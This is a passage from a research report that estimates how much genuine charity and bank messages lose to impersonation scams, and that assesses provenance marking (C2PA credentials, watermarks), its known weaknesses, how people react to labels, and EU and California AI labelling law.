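Donors have changed how they give, however. Fewer say they responded to a mailed appeal, and more say they gave through a charity's own website, which 33% used in 2025. In comparison, 7% responded to a phone appeal and 6% gave by text. Donors who go to the charity's own website avoid most impersonation, just as readers of Süddeutsche Zeitung were safe on the newspaper's own site. The shift began before generative AI, and convenience is enough to explain it.

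A second survey, of 1,030 American adults, comes from Charity Navigator and a partner firm. Uchida (2026), in *Trust in charities vs. connectedness*, reports that 27% had come to trust charities more over the past few years, while 19% had come to trust them less. Most of the 19% blamed a general mistrust of institutions. But 64% said they begin with some suspicion when they meet a new charity, including nearly 44% of those who trust charities completely. On a five-point scale, local community charities scored 3.79, large well-known ones 3.40, and small unfamiliar ones 2.87.

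Charity Navigator benefits if donors think they need help judging charities. Still, the low score for unknown charities fits the earlier evidence that distrust spreads most easily to organisations people don't know. A survey about charities in general would miss that harm.

Suspicion does not always reduce giving. Respondents who called themselves extremely sceptical of charities gave an average of $1,160 in the past year, compared with $894 among those who were not sceptical at all. A few large donors can skew such averages, and people who give a lot may grow wary because they receive more appeals, both real and fake. In the AP-NORC poll, 41% of people aged 60 or over who had encountered scam attempts said some involved a charitable donation or disaster relief, compared with 14% of those under 30. Many older donors have therefore received what they took to be a fake appeal, during years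 when Give.org found no fall in trust.

### Trust in strangers

Americans' trust in one another has fallen, but most of the decline came too early for AI to have caused it. In the General Social Survey, the share of adults who said most people can be trusted dropped from 46% in 1972 to 34% in 2018. Pew also found 34% when it asked the question in 2023 and 2024.

National trust in strangers could look steady even if scams had made their victims less trusting. In the AP-NORC poll, 17% of adults said a scam had tricked them into giving away money. If each of them had become ten percentage points less likely to trust strangers, the national share of adults who trust strangers would be only 1.7 points lower, which would be hard to detect in a survey of ordinary size.

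## How large the damage could be

Records of unanswered calls and texts do not show how many would have been answered if criminals had never impersonated the senders. Estimating that number requires assumptions, so the estimates in this section are this report's own, and readers who doubt an input can change it and recalculate. One calculation scales down the effect that scandals had on charitable giving. The other puts realistic numbers into the model of a bank customer's decision.

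Both try to estimate the share of gifts, replies and other responses to genuine messages that an institution loses each year because of impersonation scams. They include scams made without AI, because victims seldom know whether a criminal used it. AI adds only part of this loss, and the bank calculation gives some idea of how much.

### Charity appeals, judged by scandals

For a charity that criminals impersonate, the formula is:

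yearly loss = share of the audience whose view a scam changes × fall in response among them × victim discount

The audience is everyone who receives the charity's appeals. The victim discount is the fraction of a scandal-sized reaction that remains after allowing for the charity's innocence, so 0.1 means the reaction is one tenth as large. A charity that nobody impersonated loses only a fraction of the result, called the spillover share.

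The share of the audience has to be estimated from surveys of scams in general. According to Claims Journal's *Americans Are Inundated With Scams. Why Do So Few Victims Report Them?* (2026), a Gallup poll of 5,173 adults found that scammers had personally deceived 6% of Americans in 2025. False charities probably deceived few of them, since charity fraud made up only 662 of the roughly one million complaints the FBI received that year. Counting friends and relatives who heard about the scam, 2% seems a fair low estimate.

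The middle value, 10%, counts people who noticed a fake appeal without falling for it. In the AP-NORC poll, among people contacted by scammers, the share who had encountered a false donation or disaster appeal ranged from 14% of those under 30 to 41% of those aged 60 or over. The middle value assumes that a quarter of the audience has noticed a fake and that two in five of those people now doubt genuine appeals. The high value, 40%, assumes an older audience in which everyone who noticed a fake became doubtful. The poll answers probably cover several years, so both values may be too high for a single year.

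The low value for the fall in response is nearly 6%, the drop in Catholic households' giving implied by a lasting 1.3% decline in local giving after an abuse scandal. This average includes Catholics whose giving the scandal did not affect, so the fall among the others must have been larger. The middle value is 30%, which is how much donations fell when press coverage accompanied a warning about an American charity, and also when a door-to-door appeal offered people a "do not disturb" box.

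The high value, 60%, is the fall in the Chinese Red Cross's income in 2011. Part of that fall came from a lack of major disasters, so the scandal alone caused less than the full 60%. But the figure is an average that includes donors who did not care about the scandal, so those who did care must have cut their giving by more than the average. Nobody knows how much these two errors offset each other.

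The larger figure from China, an 86.6% fall in donations to charities over one quarter, is an upper extreme and does not belong in a yearly estimate. Even if it had been accurate for the whole sector, one such quarter followed by normal giving would have reduced the year's donations by about 22%.

The victim discount has the least evidence behind it, because nobody has measured how much less people blame an organisation once they learn that it was a victim. The high value of 0.8 is based on the Red Cross, which lost income despite denying any link to Guo Meimei, although it was not purely a victim. After the emissions scandal, sentiment towards other German car makers worsened about an eighth as much as sentiment towards Volkswagen, which suggests a low value of roughly 0.1 for an innocent firm. An impersonated charity shares its whole name with the fraud, not just a nationality, so 0.1 is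 probably close to the lowest plausible value. The middle value of 0.3 is a guess between the two.

The spillover share could be zero, since giving across the sector did not visibly fall after the Oxfam scandal. Fluskey (2018), in *Levels of giving remain high, despite safeguarding scandals*, compared the effect to a ripple, with Oxfam at the centre, other international aid charities in the next band and the rest far away. He was writing on behalf of fundraisers, but surveys that found lower confidence mainly in aid charities fit his description. A reasonable middle value is 0.15, because giving in the zip codes next to a Catholic scandal fell about a sixth as much as in the zip code itself, and the Volkswagen ratio is an eighth. The high value is 0.5, because the number of religious employees in the neighbouring zip codes fell nearly half as much.

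| Input | Low | Middle | High | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of audience whose view a scam changes in a year | 2% | 10% | 40% | Low: victims and those close to them. Middle: two in five of those who noticed a fake appeal. High: all who noticed one, in an older audience |
| Fall in response among them | 6% | 30% | 60% | Low: Catholic households. Middle: publicised charity warnings. High: Chinese Red Cross, 2011 |
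| Victim discount | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.8 | Low: other German car makers. Middle: a guess. High: Red Cross losses despite its denial |
| **Yearly loss, impersonated charity** | **0.01%** | **0.9%** | **19%** | Product of the three rows above |
| Spillover share | 0 | 0.15 | 0.5 | Low: Oxfam. Middle: giving near Catholic scandals. High: religious employment near them |
| **Yearly loss, similar charity nobody impersonated** | **0** | **0.14%** | **10%** | Previous result × spillover share |

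A charity that receives 10,000 gifts a year in reply to its appeals would lose about one of those gifts in the low case, 90 in the middle case and 1,900 in the high case. If appeals bring in a fifth of the charity's total income and nothing else changes, the middle case would reduce that income by less than 0.2%.

The middle case can be checked against the best-measured scandal. Multiplying the local decline of 1.3% by the middle discount of 0.3 gives 0.4%, about half the table's figure. The table may therefore be a little pessimistic, although the 1.3% comes from the tax returns of whole neighbourhoods, where most people were not Catholic.

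### Which charity input matters most

Because the formula multiplies its inputs, the ones with the widest plausible range affect the result most. The next table shows the loss when one input is set to its low or high value and the others stay at their middle values. With every input at its middle value, the loss is 0.9%.

| Input moved | Loss at its low value | Loss at its high value | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
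| Share of audience | 0.18% | 3.6% | 20 |
| Fall in response | 0.18% | 1.8% | 10 |
| Victim discount | 0.3% | 2.4% | 8 |

The number of people whose view changes therefore matters more than how strongly each reacts. For a charity that nobody impersonated, the loss also depends on the spillover share, and changing that share alone raises the loss from zero to 0.45%.

The loss would reach the extremes of 0.01% or 19% only if all three guesses were wrong in the same direction. If each range has a 90% chance of containing the true value and the errors are independent, the combined range for the loss is about 0.06% to 4%. But the errors are probably not independent, because a fake appeal that makes the national news reaches more of the audience, alarms each person more and brings the charity's own conduct under scrutiny, which raises all three inputs. The high case is best read as the loss from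 one notorious episode, and a charity whose own faults then came to light could lose more.

### How many messages from a bank are fake

Applying the decision model to bank alerts requires the base rate of fakes, b, which no bank publishes. It can be estimated from counts of genuine and fake messages, though these counts come from different countries and years.

Bank of America (2026) sent 13.3 billion alerts in 2025 and had a little more than 38 million subscribers, or about 350 alerts per subscriber, nearly one a day. In the AP-NORC poll, 58% of Americans said they received suspected scams daily, while Gallup found about 40%. Pew Research Center's *Online Scams and Attacks in America Today* (2025) found that most people get scam calls, texts and emails at least weekly.

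Few scam texts pose as banks. *An Overview of 7726 User Reports* (2025) analyses 1.2 million reports that British mobile users made over four months of 2024 to 7726, a number for forwarding suspicious texts. Banking scams made up 9.1% of the distinct scam texts, or 16% of those that the researchers could classify. The reports also included 7,143 texts carrying one-time passcodes. Some of these texts had gone to the wrong phone, and some people may have pressed "delete and report" when they only meant to delete, but the reports do include genuine messages that looked suspicious.

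A customer who receives one suspected scam a day gets about 33 fake bank messages a year, or 9.1% of those scams. If she also receives 350 genuine alerts, b, the fake share of her bank messages, is 33/383, or about 9%. At one suspected scam a week, she gets about five fakes a year and b is 1.3%. For a customer who has not signed up for alerts and hears from her bank 20 times a year, b is 19% with weekly scams and 62% with daily ones.

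These figures include fakes in the name of any bank, and she can dismiss a text from a bank she does not use. If a quarter of the fakes impersonate her bank, the 9% falls to 2.3%. But the figures also miss some fakes, because people only report the ones they notice.

### When ignoring the bank becomes the better choice

In the decision model, a customer should act on a convincing message only if the chance that it is genuine exceeds L/(L + B). Combining that rule with the formula for the chance itself shows that ignoring every message becomes better once

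b > h / (h + m × L/B)

As before, h is the share of genuine messages that pass inspection, m is the share of fakes that pass, L is the loss from a fake, and B is the benefit from a genuine message.

The email test by Winokur and colleagues gives h = 0.89 and m = 0.25. The results were almost the same for account and security notices, the emails most like a bank's, at 0.92 and 0.24, though the set contained only 14 of them and was judged by 30 people. Text messages seem much harder to judge. Timko, Hernandez Castillo and Rahman, in *Understanding Influences on SMS Phishing Detection*, showed 187 Americans screenshots of nine genuine and seven fake texts, mostly in the names of well-known companies such as Amazon and PayPal. When participants gave a definite answer, they accepted 44% of the genuine texts and 33% of the fakes. They had no firm view on about a quarter of the messages.

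In an earlier round, before anyone had mentioned scams, the same participants said they would probably or definitely not respond to 47% of the genuine texts and 52% of the fakes. Some of the genuine texts came from a shop and an insurer, and many people would have ignored those anyway. Still, participants would have ignored nearly as large a share of the genuine texts as of the fakes.

The next table shows the base rate of fakes above which a customer who cannot check is better off ignoring everything. The last row assumes fakes so good that 90% of them pass as genuine.

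| Inspection results used | L = B | L = 20B | L = 100B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emails (h = 0.89, m = 0.25) | 78% | 15% | 3.4% |
| Texts (h = 0.44, m = 0.33) | 57% | 6.2% | 1.3% |
| Near-perfect fakes (h = 0.95, m = 0.90) | 51% | 5.0% | 1.0% |

Gallup's figures allow a rough estimate of the ratio L/B. About half of the people whose household lost money to a scam in 2025 lost between $125 and $2,000. If a typical loss is $500 and a routine alert is worth $25 to the customer because it helps them avoid a late fee or catch an error early, L is 20 times B. If the alert is worth only $5, L is 100 times B.

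For the subscriber who meets one suspected scam a day, about 9% of messages are fake (b ≈ 9%). At L = 20B, she should still act on an email that convinces her, because 9% is below the 15% limit. Near-perfect fakes would lower the limit to 5%, and she should then stop acting on such emails. Better fakes therefore harm message trust among customers like her, for whom between 5% and 15% of messages are fake. Customers below that range can keep trusting convincing messages, and those above it already had reason to stop. For texts the limit is already 6.2%, so she should be ignoring them now.

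A customer who gets 20 genuine messages a year should ignore them in every row at L = 20B, even if scams arrive only once a week. A bank that writes less often to avoid bothering customers makes this problem worse, because fakes become a larger share of the messages sent in its name.

Urgent fraud warnings do even worse, although a customer gains as much from a real one as she loses to a fake. ABA Banking Journal (2023) reported that fake bank security warnings were the most common type of scam in a random sample of 1,000 text scams that the FTC examined. If a customer receives eight fake warnings in her bank's name and two real ones each year, b is 80%, above every limit in the L = B column.

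Calls are probably similar. The Independent's *People receiving two scam calls each week on average, survey indicates* (2026) reports a British poll of 2,000 people, who received about 104 scam calls a year each on average. The lender Nationwide commissioned the poll while promoting a feature that helps customers check calls, so it had an interest in a high number. If 9% of the calls pose as banks, as with texts, each person gets nine or ten fake bank calls a year and perhaps two real ones.

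If fakes were nearly perfect, about a fifth of convincing warnings would be genuine, so it would be foolish either to act on one immediately or to ignore it. Phoning the bank is worthwhile if what a real warning would save the customer is worth more than five times the time and effort of the call, as it nearly always is when the warning is about a theft from her savings. People who can check would therefore probably respond to urgent alerts later, and people who cannot or do not check would probably miss real ones.

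### Which bank input matters most

The email results with L = 20B give a limit of 15%. Changing the ratio L/B from that starting point affects the limit most. The limit falls from 78% to 3.4% as L rises from B to 100B, but only from 31% to 4.7% as the share of fakes that pass rises from 10% to 90%.

The pass rate of genuine messages matters less, even at its lowest. *Mitigating Smishing* (2024) cites an experiment by Faklaris, Lipford and Tabassum in which 76.5% of participants wrongly judged simulated genuine texts to be fake. If only 23.5% of customers accepted a genuine message, the limit would fall to 4.4%, using the email value of m. In Winokur's test, each extra feature typical of phishing, such as a link or urgent wording, cut the odds of accepting a genuine email by about 32%. Adding two of these features would lower acceptance from 89% to roughly 79%, and the limit from 15% to 13%.

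The ratio is also easy to overstate, because acting on a fake does not always lead to a loss. Some people stop before they pay, and others get a refund. If only one person in ten who acts on a fake loses $500, L averages $50, or twice B. The limits then rise to 64% for emails, 40% for texts and 35% for near-perfect fakes, and the alert subscriber should keep responding even when the fakes are near-perfect.

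B differs just as much between people. In *International Students and Scams* (2025), a student waiting to hear from recruiters still answered random calls for fear of missing one. Another was inclined to report every message as junk and said, "I'm losing the authentic messages." Both students may have judged their own stakes correctly. Ofcom found that about half of the landline users who would sometimes answer a call marked as possible fraud said they would do so because they might otherwise miss something important.

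### Why the two calculations disagree

The charity calculation's middle estimate is a loss of about 1%. In the bank calculation, each customer either responds as before or ignores everything, and plausible inputs put many customers in each group. The two results match only if about one customer in a hundred stops responding.

Much of the gap comes from the difference between what people do and what would serve them best. Scandal figures record what real donors did, and most kept giving as before. The model describes someone who knows the base rate of fakes, has no way to check and never acts out of habit. Few customers are like that, so the number who stop must be much smaller than the number who would have good reason to.

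The stakes also differ. When a fake appeal takes only the $40 that a donor meant to give, L is about equal to B. Winokur's emails included six about workplace giving campaigns, and people accepted 87% of the genuine ones and 20% of the fakes. At those rates, a donor should keep responding until 81% of appeals are fake. The model's result for charities is therefore consistent with the scandal evidence that most giving survives. If the fake also steals card details and costs her $500, she should stop responding once 26% of appeals are fake, or 8% if the fakes are near-perfect. Probably few donors think about card theft when they read an appeal, which helps both charities and criminals.

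The victim discount explains some of the rest. The discount makes sense for institutional trust, because a fair-minded donor does not blame a charity for a crime against it. But the charity's innocence is irrelevant to someone who only doubts that an appeal is genuine. Without the discount, the middle charity loss rises from 0.9% to 3%. Scandals provide no evidence on this kind of doubt, so the charity table probably understates the loss of message trust.

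Data on how people behave, rather than ideal choices, give a rough estimate for bank calls that falls between the two extremes. In the Nationwide poll, 28% were not confident that they could spot a genuine call from their bank. In New Haven, 17% of people neither answered contact tracers' calls nor called back. If the unconfident bank customers missed genuine calls at the same rate, banks would fail to reach about 5% of the customers they phone. Some of those customers would have missed the call anyway, because the New Haven figure includes people who were busy, ill or uninterested. So 5% is best treated as a ceiling for the average customer, but not for customers who rarely hear from their bank.

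### Where the scandal analogy breaks down

A scandal is a single shock, after which trust can recover. UK Fundraising (2019) reported daily tracking data in which trust in Oxfam fell sharply in February 2018 and began to rise again within weeks. Fake appeals keep arriving, so new people become wary while others recover. Suppose that each year a share a of the people who are not yet wary become so, and a share r of the wary recover. The wary share of the audience then settles where the two flows balance, at

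a / (a + r)

With a at 10% and r at 50%, about 17% of the audience is wary at any time, and the middle estimate of the charity loss rises from 0.9% to 1.5%. If only 10% recover each year, half the audience is wary and the loss is 4.5%. Studies disagree about how long recovery takes. The effects in the misinformation experiments were gone after a week, but Gurun and colleagues found that investors had not returned to investment advisers after four years, and Bottan and Perez-Truglia found that giving had not recovered after more than ten. For scams that continue, the speed of recovery may matter as much as anything in the table.

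People also adapt, which can lower a. Somebody who already expects fakes learns little from one more. In both 2022 and 2024, roughly seven in ten British mobile users who let some calls go unanswered told Ofcom they did so to avoid spam and suspicious callers. Since so many people already avoid these calls, a new wave of fakes would deter fewer people. The estimate would then be too high for phone calls, and by less for texts and emails, which people still open.

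A sector loses less when donors who stop giving to one organisation give to another instead. For example, gifts to other churches replaced perhaps a quarter of what Catholics stopped giving to theirs. However, a study by Ottoni-Wilhelm and colleagues (2019), cited by CHASM (2020), a research centre at the University of Birmingham, found that fundraising appeals raise total donations. If so, some people give only because a charity asked, and if they delete the request, they will not give that money elsewhere. Donors are also less likely to switch when criminals imitate many charities at once, since no particular charity then looks safe.

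Distrust may also be limited to one channel. Far more American donors gave through a charity's own website in 2025 than responded by phone or text, so a charity could lose most replies to its texts with little effect on its income. Small charities that rely on strangers have fewer alternatives. A bank can shift customers to its app, and customers have reason to switch even without the bank's encouragement, since 49% of the people counted in Virgin Media O2 (2026)'s list of scams seen from April to June 2026 had encountered fake messages from banks or payment providers.

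### Generalized trust

Fraud could also reduce trust in strangers. Scammers deceived 6% of American adults in 2025. If each victim became ten percentage points less likely to say that most people can be trusted, the national share who say so would fall by 0.6 points in a year.

The Catholic study's margin of error includes a larger fall, of 0.32 standard deviations, or about 15 points on a yes-or-no question that a third of people answer yes to. That would make the national fall 0.9 points a year. The study's central estimate was a slight rise, so the low estimate for the national fall is zero.

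National survey results fit the low end better. A fall of 0.6 points a year would have added up to nearly four points between 2018 and 2024, yet in both years 34% of Americans said that most people can be trusted. Other changes could have hidden a decline, and fewer people may have lost money to scams in the earlier years. About one adult in ten has fallen for more than one scam, so adding up the yearly falls also overstates the cumulative effect. The effect could be larger if people who know a victim also lose trust, and 51% of Americans know someone who has lost money to a scam. If knowing a victim made half of all adults one percentage point less likely to say that most people can be trusted, the national figure would drop once by half a point, too little for most surveys to detect.

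## Marking where content came from

Based on the model of the bank customer, an easy and reliable way to tell genuine messages from fakes would probably help, whatever the size of these losses. One candidate is provenance marking, which attaches a signed record or a watermark to content to show where it came from or how it was made. A charity could use a signed record to show that a video is its own, and an AI company could use a watermark to identify pictures its software produced.

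### Signing a charity's video appeal

The leading system comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group whose members include Adobe, Microsoft, Google, Meta and Amazon. The group publishes an open standard for records called Content Credentials. For example, a charity could film an appeal after an earthquake using equipment that supports the standard at every stage.

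1. The camera creates a manifest, a record of the device and the time of filming. It also computes a hash, a short code derived from the file's contents that changes if the contents change. It puts the hash in the manifest and signs the manifest with a secret key.
2. An editor cuts the footage. The editing program adds a new manifest that lists the edits and any use of AI, computes a fresh hash and signs again.
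3. The charity signs the finished video with its own key. A certificate, a digital document from a recognised issuer, links that key to its holder.
4. A donor's app checks that the signature is intact and that the signer's certificate appears on a trust list of accepted signers. It then recomputes the hash and compares it with the one in the manifest.

If a criminal changes the bank account number in the last frame, the new hash won't match the one in the manifest and the check fails. If he rewrites the manifest instead, he breaks the signature.

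A successful check shows who signed the file and that nobody has altered the protected parts since, but not that the earthquake happened or that the charity will spend the money well. Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) stress in *Media Integrity and Authentication* that a viewer's trust in the content should depend on her trust in the signer. They work at Microsoft, which helped found the coalition, so they have no obvious reason to play down what the standard can do.

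### Watermarks in the picture itself

An invisible watermark is a pattern of slight changes that an AI system makes to the pixels or sound when it generates a picture or recording. People don't notice the pattern, but a matching detector can find it. Google's SynthID is the best-known example. Because the pattern is part of the picture, it can survive a screenshot or an upload that would remove a manifest.

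Watermarks have weaknesses that signed records lack. A detector looks for a faint pattern in noisy data, so its result is less certain than a hash comparison, and an attacker may be able to forge the pattern on a genuine photograph. Skilled attackers can also remove it, and Young and colleagues cite research that achieved near-perfect removal with little loss of picture or sound quality. Watermarks in text are weaker still, since paraphrasing damages them and detectors perform worse on short passages. This makes them very poorly suited to a two-line text about a blocked bank card.

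The two methods can support each other. A watermark can carry a reference number that leads to a copy of the manifest in a database, so a checker can recover a manifest that somebody stripped from the file. Young and colleagues worked through 60 combinations of results from manifests, watermarks and fingerprinting, which compares a file with a database of known files. Only 20 gave high confidence that the file was the one its signer had signed, and all 20 depended on an exact match with the hash in a manifest.

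A charity's video might pass through a messaging app that compresses it. The watermark may survive and lead to the right manifest, but the compressed file no longer matches the hash. Young and colleagues advise against showing such uncertain results to the public, because people might trust them too much. A donor who checked the video would then learn nothing, even though it was genuine.

### What a check can show

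The next table sets out what follows from each result.

| Result of the check | What it supports | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Valid signature by the charity | The holder of the charity's key signed this file | Whether the appeal is true, and who sent this copy |
| Valid signature by a camera | A camera with an accepted key signed this file | Who held the camera, and what it was pointed at |
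| AI watermark | An AI system probably made or edited some of it | Whether anyone intends to deceive |
| No mark | Very little, while most genuine content has none | Nearly everything |

Even a valid manifest can contain a false statement. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) points out that a manifest claiming human authorship can pass every cryptographic check even if an AI model generated the picture. The signature protects the statement from later changes but does not show that it is true.

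More simply, a criminal can copy the charity's signed video unaltered and post it above his own donation link. The signature remains valid because the charity did sign the video, but the money goes to the criminal. A signature covers only the file, not the page, account or message around it. The charity can reduce this risk by showing its web address in the video, where a criminal cannot change it without invalidating the signature.

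A criminal can similarly buy a camera that signs its pictures, photograph a real crowd outside a real hospital and attach a false appeal. The signature would correctly show that the picture came from a camera.

### Where the record gets lost or forged

The most common problem with provenance credentials is that they get lost. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, screenshots, re-encoding and most upload routes strip them, and adding them is voluntary. Young and colleagues expect that, until the standard is more common, a check of most files will find neither a manifest nor a recoverable watermark. Even when the credentials survive, platforms display them in very different ways, so a donor may not recognise them from one service to the next.

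Forgery is rarer but more damaging, because it misleads the people who rely on the mark. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026), the first comprehensive independent security analysis of the standard, describes how a researcher, Adam Horshack, used a Nikon Z6 III camera to sign an AI image. Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025. Months later, Adobe's checking tool still reported the signature as valid, while another tool, Verifieddit, reported it as invalid. Neither mentioned that Nikon had revoked the certificate.

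The standard makes checking for revoked certificates optional, partly to protect viewers' privacy. If a bank lost control of its key and cancelled the certificate, some apps could still approve a criminal's video.

Golaszewski and colleagues also found that:

- An attacker could replace the timestamp on a signed file without detection.
- Files from Google's Pixel 10 Pro phone left the location data unprotected, so an attacker could give a genuine picture a false location and still pass the check.
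- An image from an official pilot scheme in Arizona passed in January 2025 and failed a year later, although nobody had changed the file.

The false location could matter in a disaster appeal, where a fraudster could use a real photograph of damage in one country to raise money for another. The Arizona failure could hurt an honest charity, whose old appeal might look suspect just because a certificate had expired.

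They conclude that nobody should yet rely on the standard for high-stakes uses such as financial disclosures, journalism or legal evidence. The flaws they found are in how the standard uses cryptography, not in the cryptography itself, so better rules could fix many of them. Version 2.3 of the standard and the Pixel 10 Pro adopted some of their suggestions. Version 2.4, from April 2026, addressed none of their remaining concerns.

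The coalition launched a programme in 2025 that certifies products and lists the accepted ones. Young and colleagues regard it as a foundation for reliable checks, partly because it now assigns security levels to certificates. Golaszewski and colleagues object that it relies largely on companies' reports about their own products and that nobody examines the source code. The contradictory verdicts on the Nikon image support this objection, at least for the checking tools.

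A bank or charity can avoid some of these problems by signing its files on a well-protected server. Young and colleagues consider keys on ordinary offline cameras much easier to attack. An institution that signs finished videos centrally can therefore offer a stronger guarantee than a volunteer with a signing camera. That guarantee still depends on the donor's software recognising a cancelled key.

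### How people react to intact and broken records

Ashraf cites the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) for the finding that people distrust genuine content more when its provenance record is incomplete or falsified than when it has none. The finding comes from *Examining the Impact of Provenance-Enabled Media on Trust and Accuracy Perceptions* (2023), in which Feng, Ritchie and colleagues showed 595 people in the United States and Britain an imitation Twitter feed with nine pictures and videos. Participants rated their trust in each item on a five-point scale, then again with provenance records attached.

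About half of the participants saw only intact records. The others saw a mixture of intact, incomplete and invalid records. "Incomplete" meant that somebody had edited the file with a program that doesn't support the standard, and "invalid" meant that somebody had tampered with the record. The researchers assigned these labels themselves and did not explain them, because they wanted to see people's first reactions. The table shows the average change in trust between the two rounds.

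| Record shown | Items that matched their claims | Items that did not |
|---|---|---|
| Intact, in a feed with only intact records | +0.05 | −0.24 |
| Intact, in a feed with some faulty records | +0.19 | −0.15 |
| Incomplete | −0.53 | −0.66 |
| Invalid | −1.14 | −0.68 |

The +0.05 is indistinguishable from zero. Intact records mainly helped by exposing fakes. When the record showed that someone had combined several pictures to deceive, trust fell by 0.65 to 0.75 points and belief in the claim fell by 0.8 to 0.9.

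However, a faulty record harmed an honest institution far more than an intact one helped it. If the averages carried over to a charity's posts, the harm from incomplete records would outweigh the gain from intact ones once more than about 26% of posts had incomplete records (0.19 / (0.19 + 0.53)). For invalid records, the threshold would be about 14%. Incomplete records can arise without fraud, such as when a volunteer crops a video in the wrong app.

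The evidence for the drop in trust is weaker than the size of the drop suggests. Each kind of faulty record appeared on only two items, and everyone rated the items without records first, so some of the change may come from seeing them a second time. Comparing people who saw the same item with different records avoids the problem of repeated viewing. On one genuine news article, trust fell by 1.13 points more with an invalid record than with an intact one. On another, it fell by 0.48 points more with an incomplete record than with an intact one. It is uncertain whether a bank's video would lose as much trust, since the bank's customers already have an opinion of it.

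Feng and colleagues think participants confused the credibility of the record with that of the content. One participant suggested replacing "incomplete credentials" with "unreliable source." Others didn't know what the record's mention of Adobe meant, and at least one took it as a sign of manipulation. Yet participants rated the display's clarity 4.11 out of 5, so people can misread a mark without noticing.

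A criminal could exploit this reaction by damaging the provenance record of a charity's genuine video and circulating the copy, so that donors see a warning on authentic footage. Ashraf predicts, as a hypothesis to test, that criminals will increasingly corrupt or imitate provenance marks as more institutions adopt them. The Nikon case shows only that one kind of forgery is possible.

### Belief in unmarked items

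Marks can also change what people think of unmarked items. In *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025) showed 1,354 people in the United States and the European Union news posts with pictures and asked whether the claims were true. Both true and false claims could come with a photograph or an AI-generated picture. One group saw no labels, a second saw the label "AI-Generated" on the AI pictures, and a third saw some labels in the wrong places.

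Participants correctly rejected false claims with AI pictures slightly more often when the pictures were labelled (84.9%) than when they were not (82.1%). But those in the labelled groups were more likely to believe false claims with ordinary photographs, and less likely to believe true claims with AI pictures. They seem to have treated the label as a sign that the claim was false, and its absence as some reassurance that it was true.

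Overall, d′, the measure of how well people tell true from false, fell from 0.47 without labels to 0.41 with them, a small drop that was only just statistically significant. This contradicts the hope that labels would make people think harder about everything they see. Other warnings in this report mostly made people doubt more of everything, but these labels left the general leaning towards doubt unchanged and shifted belief from labelled posts to unlabelled ones.

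The pattern resembles the implied truth effect, which Höltervennhoff and colleagues describe from earlier work on fact-checks. When some false headlines carry a warning, people tend to believe those without one more, assuming that someone has checked them. There is a weaker hint of this in Feng's data, where people trusted items with intact records 0.08 points more when other items in the feed had faulty records.

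A fake charity appeal that uses a stolen photograph of a real disaster needs no AI label, and may seem more credible because other posts have one. An honest charity may lose credibility if it illustrates its work with a labelled AI picture. A charity's photo can even be labelled by accident, because some photo apps apply AI touch-ups without the user noticing.

Labels on AI content also affect trust in the sender. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) reviews research which found that news organisations lost trust when they used generated images instead of photographs. People reacted better when the organisation said it wanted to protect someone's privacy than when it said it wanted to save money. A charity that used AI to hide the faces of children in its care might benefit from giving the same explanation. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites 13 preregistered experiments, with more than 3,000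 participants, in which people trusted others less after learning that those others had used AI.

People who are wary of a message may still act on it, though. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), 1,601 Americans read a message about a public policy. Telling them that an AI had written it did not significantly change how much it persuaded them. A label on a scam message might therefore protect fewer people than the drop in belief it causes would suggest, although readers have more reason to be careful with their savings than with their opinion on a policy.

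These experiments labelled AI-made content. None tested how donors respond to a small charity's unsigned appeals once they are used to seeing signed ones from large charities. Young and colleagues expect that people may grow sceptical of content without a record as records become common. They note that people filming human rights abuses may not have suitable equipment to create one. Small charities could face a similar problem, and donors already trust unfamiliar charities less than well-known ones.

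### Who marks content in late 2026

Camera makers started with expensive models. Leica's M11-P, released in October 2023, was the first consumer camera to sign its pictures. Nikon's Z6 III, Canon's EOS R1 and EOS R5 Mark II, and Google's Pixel 10 phones followed. Adobe adds credentials in its editing programs, and several AI image generators attach them to the images they make.

Facebook, TikTok and LinkedIn have adopted the C2PA standard to help them find AI content. Höltervennhoff and colleagues report that most platforms still rely on users to declare it, except when it was made with the platforms' own tools. Fraudsters have no reason to declare it.

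AI companies have also begun to mark text. Uuk (2026) reports in *The Watermarking Era* that Anthropic has explained how it will mark the text its Claude models write, and that experts reject claims that watermarking makes the writing worse. But marks on text have the weaknesses already described, and a criminal can use a model whose developer adds none. Ferrara notes that watermarks can work in controlled systems but do nothing about content made outside them.

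An institution that wants to use provenance marks in 2026 can easily sign its own videos. It has much less control over whether the record reaches the recipient, or what they see if it does.

### Legal duties in the European Union and California

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. According to the European Commission, it requires providers, the companies that supply AI systems, to make sure people know when they are dealing directly with an AI system and to put machine-readable marks on generated content. Deployers, the people and organisations that use the systems, must disclose deepfakes. They must also disclose AI-written text on matters of public interest if no person has reviewed it or taken editorial control.

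AI systems already on the market before 2 August had until 2 December 2026 to start marking their output, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026) gives the maximum fine for failing to mark output as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The law requires marking but not use of the C2PA standard. The European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) announces a voluntary code with practical steps for companies that want help complying.

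The duty to disclose deepfakes will have little direct effect on criminals, who already risk prison for fraud. The duty on providers to mark AI-generated content matters more, because regulators can find those companies. It means that output from the most convenient tools carries a mark, which may reveal the fraud if a criminal is careless.

According to Orrick's *EU AI Act* (2026), which summarises the Commission's guidelines, providers must design AI agents (programs that carry out tasks for someone) to disclose that they are artificial and on whose behalf they are acting. Honest institutions will comply. If a bank uses such an agent to call customers, the agent will begin by saying that it is an AI, while a criminal's cloned voice will claim to be human. Since people trust senders less after such disclosures, some customers may find the fraudulent call more reassuring.

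California's AI Transparency Act goes further in requiring platforms to pass on marks showing where content came from. Young and colleagues, writing in January 2026 while amendments were under way, give three dates for when its duties take effect.

| From | Who | Main duty |
|---|---|---|
| August 2026 | Providers of generative AI | Offer users a visible label, add a hidden one with the provider's name, system version and date, and supply a public detection tool |
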